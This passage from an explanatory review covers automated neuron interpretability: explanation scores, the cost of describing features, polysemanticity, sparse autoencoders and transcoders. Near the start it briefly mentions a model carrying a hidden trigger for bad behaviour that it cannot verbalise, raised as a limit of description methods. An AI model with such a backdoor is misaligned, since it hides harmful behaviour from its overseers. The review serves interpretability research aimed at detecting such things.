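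Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Suppose an internal state could point up, down, left or right with equal probability, and a description narrows this to left or right. The description is informative, but it doesn't raise the usual reward because left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. Their reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the state and has to remove the noise, which is easier when the description rules out up and down. On three models, this change limited the growth in unsupported claims and kept much of the gain in useful information.

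None of this settles OpenAI's caveat about concepts without words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the concern, which they call speculative, that some internal information may be "unverbalizable". Their example is a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that the model cannot put into words, although other methods can detect the trigger. Longer descriptions may not help in such cases.

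### The computing bill

Recording the activations takes little of the compute in the 2023 method. Most of it goes to GPT-4, which has to write a separate description of each neuron and then simulate that neuron on several texts. GPT-4 reportedly has about 1.75 trillion parameters, over a thousand times as many as GPT-2 XL. Each simulation prompt also has to include worked examples. EleutherAI estimates that simulating one feature on five texts takes about 24,000 input tokens. At that rate, simulating every neuron in GPT-2 XL would take 7.4 billion.

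In 2024 EleutherAI estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 to explain 1.5 million GPT-2 features, or 13 cents each. Its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 (less than 0.1 cents each) or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (about 0.6 cents each). Transluce, an interpretability startup, has put its cost at 4.6 cents a neuron. At EleutherAI's rates, explaining the 16 million features that Gao and colleagues extracted from GPT-4 would cost about $2.1 million with the earlier methods and $14,000 with its Llama pipeline.

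The figure of about 150 times overstates the saving a little. Part of the saving comes from using a cheaper model, and with Claude it is only about 24 times. EleutherAI's token count also matches a slow form of simulation that predicts one token at a time. OpenAI had described a way to predict all the tokens at once with about a fifth of the input, but it needs the probabilities the simulator gives to tokens in its own prompt, which providers of the leading closed models do not disclose.

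EleutherAI's 2025 paper gives prices for scoring each feature on 100 texts:

| Scoring method | Llama 70B, cents per feature | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cents per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.59 | 5.5 |
| Fuzzing | 0.68 | 6.2 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 3.6 | 31.5 |
| Simulation, token by token | 18.7 | 219 |

In detection, the scoring model uses the description to predict which texts activate the feature. It doesn't have to identify where in the text the feature activates, so a description can score well even if it names the wrong word. In fuzzing, certain words in each text are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right places. A description that names the right words but omits the context they need can also score well. Both methods use yes-or-no judgments and don't measure how strongly the feature activates. Like simulation, they also tend to favor descriptions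 that are too broad. An even cheaper method, at about 0.05 cents, uses a small model to measure how similar the description is to each text.

The loss from using fuzzing seems small. When people rated 81 descriptions against texts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation, 0.59 with detection and 0.32 with the similarity method. But EleutherAI had earlier found that the scoring model in fuzzing was very bad at spotting wrongly marked texts, even though the marks were on random words.

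Natural-language autoencoders again require a lot of computing. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Each description is about 500 tokens long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging the internal states over as many as 256 tokens. Averaging made it easier to notice when a model was inventing facts over a long passage, as long as the averaged span was no longer than the passage. But it made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply and the averaging diluted it.

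## Would other directions or units be easier to explain than neurons?

OpenAI's main example of a neuron too complicated for a short phrase was a polysemantic one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a clear case from a small language model they trained at Anthropic, a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A phrase that names one of these leaves out the other three, and a phrase broad enough to cover all four would fit so much other text that it would predict almost nothing. A list of all four would work, but such a list would be harder to write for the neurons Jeff Wu described in the interview excerpted by Slashdot. Those neurons respond to five or six things with no visible pattern, and GPT-4 would have to find every one of them in a handful of excerpts.

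Superposition is the usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things. A layer with 512 neurons can have only 512 directions at right angles to each other. But if most concepts are absent from most texts, a model can store many more than 512 concepts by using a different combination of neurons for each, with some interference between them. Each neuron then belongs to many combinations, so the things that activate it may have nothing in common. On this view, a combination may have a short description even when none of its neurons does.

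### Several descriptions for one neuron

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) still explain individual neurons, but give each one five descriptions. They take 1,000 texts from the top 1 percent by average activation, sort them into five clusters by meaning, and have Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro describe what the strongest texts in each cluster share. To test a description, a language model writes ten texts that fit it. The score is the chance that one of these texts activates the neuron more strongly than a random text does, so a useless description scores about 0.5.

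On a sample of GPT-2 XL neurons, the 2023 descriptions scored 0.64. The best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, and the mean over all five was 0.65. The higher figure overstates PRISM's advantage, because the best description is chosen using the test scores themselves, while the 2023 method had only one attempt. The lower figure may understate PRISM's performance, since PRISM writes five descriptions even for a neuron with one meaning, and splitting a coherent pattern across clusters lowers the average. PRISM did find variety that people had missed. OpenAI had listed one neuron in layer 47 as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it include both quantities and indefinite articles.

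*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary from neuron to neuron. GPT-4o writes broad hypotheses about a neuron and splits them into single conditions, and a clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings. GPT-4o then rewrites each group's description up to five times, guided by the scores of earlier versions. The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and a little over two per neuron in two smaller models. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.10. The scores compare the method only with a version that skips the rewriting, so they don't show that several descriptions work better than one.

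The counts of meanings may also be too high. The three descriptions of one Llama neuron are the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution, and towns anywhere in the world. Each is broader than the one before, so they look like three guesses at a single meaning. An older method described the same neuron as responding to certain American cities, often near a mention of a university, which seems at least as informative.

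Even if an explanation correctly lists both citations and Korean text as things a neuron responds to, the neuron's activation alone doesn't show which of them is present. The rest of the model has to get that information from other neurons, which is a reason to study combinations of neurons.

### Searching for a direction that GPT-4 can describe

Bills and his colleagues tried this in 2023. Atkinson and Feucht describe a search that starts from a random direction in one layer of GPT-2 XL:

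1. Give every neuron in the layer a random weight. The direction's activation at a token is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations there.
2. Have GPT-4 describe the direction and simulate its activations from the description, as it would for a neuron.
3. Hold the simulated activations fixed, and change the weights slightly in whatever way most increases the correlation between the simulated and the actual activations.
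4. Describe the new direction and repeat.

Holding the simulated activations fixed makes the search possible. Nobody can calculate how a small change in the weights would alter GPT-4's wording, but when the simulated activations are fixed, the effect on the correlation can be found with simple calculus.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. On a five-token text, neuron A's activations are 8, 0, 8, 6, 0 because it responds to both legal terms and cooking terms, and neuron B's are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 because it responds only to cooking terms. GPT-4 describes A as "legal terms" and simulates activations of 10, 0, 0, 8, 0, which gives A a score of about 0.60. If the search then gives B a weight of −1, the direction A − B has activations 8, 0, 0, 6, 0 and scores above 0.99 with the same description.

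In layer 10, the directions found this way had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The average direction scored higher than about 98.5 percent of neurons.

The comparison favors the directions, however, because the search chose them, but not the neurons, for their scores. With the simulated activations fixed, finding the best weights is a linear regression with 6,400 inputs, so the search builds a detector for whatever GPT-4's phrase describes. A high score shows that the layer contains enough information to detect legal terms, for example, but later layers might never use that combination of neurons. The procedure also doesn't ensure that a set of directions accounts for everything the layer does, and separate searches could keep finding the same easy concepts.

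### Sparse autoencoders

Training a sparse autoencoder also produces directions, but GPT-4 plays no part in choosing them. An encoder turns a layer's activations x into a long list of feature values fᵢ, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction dᵢ for each active feature, plus a constant b. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σfᵢ, where x̂ = b + Σfᵢdᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations x̂, the second penalises large or numerous feature values, and λ sets the balance between them. If the model stores each concept as its own combination of neurons, and only a few concepts are present at a time, rebuilding the activations from those combinations should give the lowest total penalty.

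Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, graded such features in two small models with Bills and colleagues' explanation score. On average, the features scored better than random directions and directions found by two standard statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. Individual scores were often modest, and the first five features in one dictionary got 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. These results come mainly from the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer, which has no neurons of its own. In MLP layers, the method found many features that were easier to interpret than neurons, but in a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score.

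Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons and decomposed that layer into 4,096 features. One member of the team graded 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activations. A grade above 8 meant that a unit was quite interpretable. The median grade was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a 0 meant the grader could not form a hypothesis. One feature responds to Hebrew text, but no neuron in the layer had Hebrew among its top examples. These results were strong, but they came from a tiny model and a single grader who belonged to the team.

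The approach was harder to apply to a large model. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports that many of the 16 million GPT-4 features had no clear pattern, or also activated on text unrelated to the concept they usually represented. OpenAI had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. Covering every concept in such a model might take billions or trillions of features. When the researchers ran GPT-4 on the autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

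The choice of baseline can easily hide that loss. Bricken and colleagues reported that their autoencoder recovered 79 percent of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions, measured against a baseline with the layer set to zero. Gao and colleagues got 98.2 percent on a similar measure for the GPT-4 autoencoder. But setting GPT-4's residual stream to zero damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

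### The recent case for neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that circuits made of neurons were no larger than circuits made of autoencoder features on a test of subject–verb agreement. They should have been much larger if neurons were as poor a unit as these results suggest. In the test, a model has to continue "The athlete that the managers" with "like" and not "likes". The researchers estimated how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributed to the choice, kept the highest-ranked neurons, and fixed the others at their average activations. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and with about 200 the model preferred the right verb almost as strongly as before.

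Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used a poor baseline, the MLP's output, in which a matrix has already mixed the neurons' activations. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating contributions removed the remaining difference from autoencoders.

A hundred neurons is still a lot to read, and the researchers say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many for a person to interpret easily. The number of neurons involved also helps explain why Huang and colleagues could not change GPT-2 XL's behaviour through any single neuron. Even a small circuit can consist of polysemantic neurons, so a neuron that helps with verb agreement in one sentence may do something unrelated in the next.

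*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with transcoder features. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, while an autoencoder only reconstructs activations at one point. In standard automated tests, transcoder features had seemed easier to interpret than autoencoder features, and both had seemed easier than neurons.

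The researchers examined 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Many of the features were near copies of neurons, meaning that each responds to nearly the same direction in the layer's input as one neuron and adds nearly the same direction to the layer's output. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, these copies made up 6 percent of the features but 58 percent of all feature activations. In the largest, they made up 37 percent of the features and 83 percent of the activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

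The copies also seem to be the most reliable features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the features that appeared in both. In transcoders with 32,000 features, nearly 80 percent of the recurring features matched a neuron. In transcoders with a million, only about 22,000 features recurred, and just under half of those matched a neuron. A feature that depends on the starting weights may still have a clear description, but the feature is weaker evidence of something the original model computes.

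Some of the copies clearly affect the model's performance. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the transcoder features that matched these neurons, accuracy fell from 94.3 percent to 30.6 percent.

The results are still consistent with polysemanticity, where one neuron has several meanings. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder on examples from the whole range of activations. Descriptions written from the strongest activations, like GPT-4's in 2023, would therefore tend to miss a neuron's other meanings.

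Neurons also did badly on specific phrases. The researchers took 1,500 common pairs of words and, for each pair, chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The feature's strongest example contained the pair 75.6 percent of the time, while the neuron's almost never did. Yet the neurons scored 0.988 out of 1 on the usual measure of detection. Apparently, a neuron can be more active on a phrase than on most other text and still respond much more strongly to something else.

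Recombining neurons can help when individual neurons are polysemantic. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, and none is specific to red. Some transcoder features combine two to four neurons into a cleaner unit for "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski call this preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve real polysemanticity, though they are unsure how much the model itself uses these features.

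These results are somewhat at odds with the 2023 scores. GPT-4's descriptions were best in the early layers of GPT-2 XL, whereas transcoders mostly copy neurons in the later half of a model. Late neurons may be good units but hard to describe from input text. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that late features are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output. The models also differ. The MLPs in Llama and Gemma, unlike those in GPT-2 XL, have an extra gate that multiplies each neuron's activation, which may let them store more concepts without activating many neurons at once.

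### Changing the subject model

A different approach is to train a model whose neurons are easier to describe. OpenAI took a step in this direction in 2023, when it raised explanation scores by using different activation functions. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so it can make training more likely to align concepts with single neurons instead of spreading them over many.

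Bricken and colleagues had hoped to eliminate superposition by making activations sparse during training. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. A toy example shows why. Suppose that four kinds of text, A, B, C and D, are equally common, each has its own correct next token, and the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model is certain about A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not make a language model's neurons fully monosemantic.

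Their argument doesn't rule out large improvements. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao, Dan Mossing and others at OpenAI made most of a model's weights zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Bricken and colleagues had instead restricted how many neurons could be active. On simple tasks, the resulting sparse-weight circuits were small enough to follow by hand, and often contained neurons with recognisable meanings. But making the weights sparser also made the models less capable, and the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than GPT-2 XL has. The method is also mainly a way to train new models, so inspecting a model already in use would still mean describing its neurons or finding better units inside it.
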